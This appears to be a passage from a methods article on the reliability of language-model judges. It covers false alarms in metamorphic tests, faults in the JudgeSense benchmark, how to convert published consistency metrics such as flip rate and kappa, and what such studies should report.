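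Cho and colleagues used a related method, applying 36 metamorphic relations to three language models on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. They inspected 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a faulty change to the input. One intended misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which altered the question too much for the answer to stay the same.

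The 62% figure may not apply to judges. Some of the false alarms occurred because a program had to decide whether two free-form answers meant the same thing, a problem that doesn't occur when a judge returns A or B. The sample also included equal numbers of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so it does not represent all violations.

Repeating the test does not remove these false alarms. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had ten runs, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. A repeat baseline in a paraphrase test likewise removes random variation, but a rewording that changes the meaning affects every run and still looks like sensitivity to wording.

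The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense had faults of this kind. One of its factuality instructions asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. A judge that answered both correctly would say NO to one and YES to the other, which the benchmark recorded as a disagreement. If a fifth of the instruction pairs included such a reversal, a perfect judge would have a flip rate of 20%. The fixed answer order described earlier instead hid instability on the pairwise tasks.

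Bellibatlu and colleagues identified the reversed question because every judge had nearly the same flip rate when it was included. When very different models get nearly the same result, the test is probably the cause. They could have converted the answers to reversed questions before comparing them, as a tester converts the letters after a swap, but they removed reversed questions from the new version instead.

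The rebuilding introduced further faults. At one stage, the instructions for factuality items alternated in the same pattern as the correct labels, so the pair of instructions revealed the answer. An attempt to balance the lengths of preferred responses made one group of items harder than the other. Human voters were unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other. The researchers found these problems by checking how well a rule could score without using the meaning of the content.

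Some differences remain in the current version. One relevance instruction puts the query near its start and another puts it almost halfway through, and paired instructions can differ in reading difficulty by up to 3.7 school grades. Bellibatlu and colleagues disregard a model-based check that unanimously approved the pairs, because the validators relied on the generator and its equivalence tests instead of judging the wording. They print all 20 instructions, so readers can judge it.

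### Which figures convert

Some published figures are the same information in different units, while others need data that papers often omit.

| Published figures | What a reader can calculate | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Flip rate among usable items | Direction of the flips |
| PC and PF | Rates of primacy and recency flips | Split between full reversals and moves to or from a tie |
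| PC, PF and one model's win rate over both orders, with no ties and a fixed original order | The full agreement table in proportions, including kappa | Uncertainty, unless the paper gives the number of items |
| Kappa alone | No flip rate | How often the judge gives each label |
| Position bias from a test with ties | No flip rate or PF | The rule for ties and the sign |
| JSS | Flip rate when the instruction changes | Any effect of answer order |
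| Correlation between scores | No shift in points | Average and spread of the scores |

For Llama, the PC of 0.80 and PF of −0.05 give a primacy flip rate of 12.5% and a recency flip rate of 7.5%, but they are not enough to calculate kappa. With no tie option and Vicuna-13B always in the same position in the original prompts, kappa would be 0.60 if Vicuna-13B won half of the stable verdicts and −0.10 if it won all or none of them. Kappa alone is not enough to calculate the flip rate either. A kappa of 0.50 means a flip rate of 25% when the two labels are equally common, but only 9% when one label makes up 90% of the verdicts in both versions.

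Converting a figure changes only its units. A conversion can turn 0.80 into 20%, but no formula can convert that 20% into the 7.7% from the other test. Comparing judges within one study is much safer, because the judges usually share the same items, prompt and tie rule.

### What a study needs to publish

*Reliability without Validity* proposes five steps for checking a judge before use. The tester should report kappa or a similar coefficient, measure position bias in both orders, repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, and use at least two different kinds of benchmark. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, the tester should also confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

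The repeats and the second benchmark are valuable, but the list omits a flip rate. This omission matters because GPT-4o-mini passes the last check, with a test-retest reliability of 0.959 on MT-Bench and a position bias of 0.047, yet it changed 38.0% of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap. The list also lacks rules for ties and errors, and a baseline at temperature 0 does not describe a judge that will run at a higher temperature.

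Rao and Callison-Burch offer a more detailed list of eleven practices. They ask researchers to name the type of judgment, publish the table of counts, explain how they handled ties and invalid outputs, and report how often each occurred. They point out that a kappa of 0.7 from a test in which the judge abstained on 40% of items is not comparable to a kappa of 0.7 from one in which it abstained on 5%.

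Figures from different studies can also differ because researchers averaged their results differently. In one example, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on one criterion and 0.2 on another. The average of the two is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, partly because the criteria have very different label rates.

This list would fix most of the problems with ties and errors. But Rao and Callison-Burch wrote it for comparisons between judges and humans, so it does not cover the repeat baseline, the judge's settings or the texts before and after a change. A consistency study should publish at least the following:

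- The full table of choice pairs for each benchmark or task. With A, B, tie and unusable as the possible outcomes in each order, a swap test has 16 counts. If the original order varied between items, the study also needs to record which answer came first.
- The rules for ties, refusals and badly formatted outputs.
- A repeat baseline for both the original and the changed prompt, under the same conditions as the main test.
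- The exact model version, provider, date, temperature, reasoning setting, output limit and full prompt.
- The source of the items, including which models wrote the answers and how the researchers selected the pairs.
- Every reworded instruction or response, with a description of how the researchers checked its meaning.

For Llama, the 16 counts from each study would show how much of the 12-point gap depends on ties. Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the pairs would still require a new test.

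Records of individual verdicts would be more useful than totals because other researchers could use them to compare judges on the same items and calculate intervals that allow for related questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues have released 31,194 such records, with the settings for each call. *Reliability without Validity* describes a planned release of about 541,000 judgments, each labelled with its item, run and answer order.
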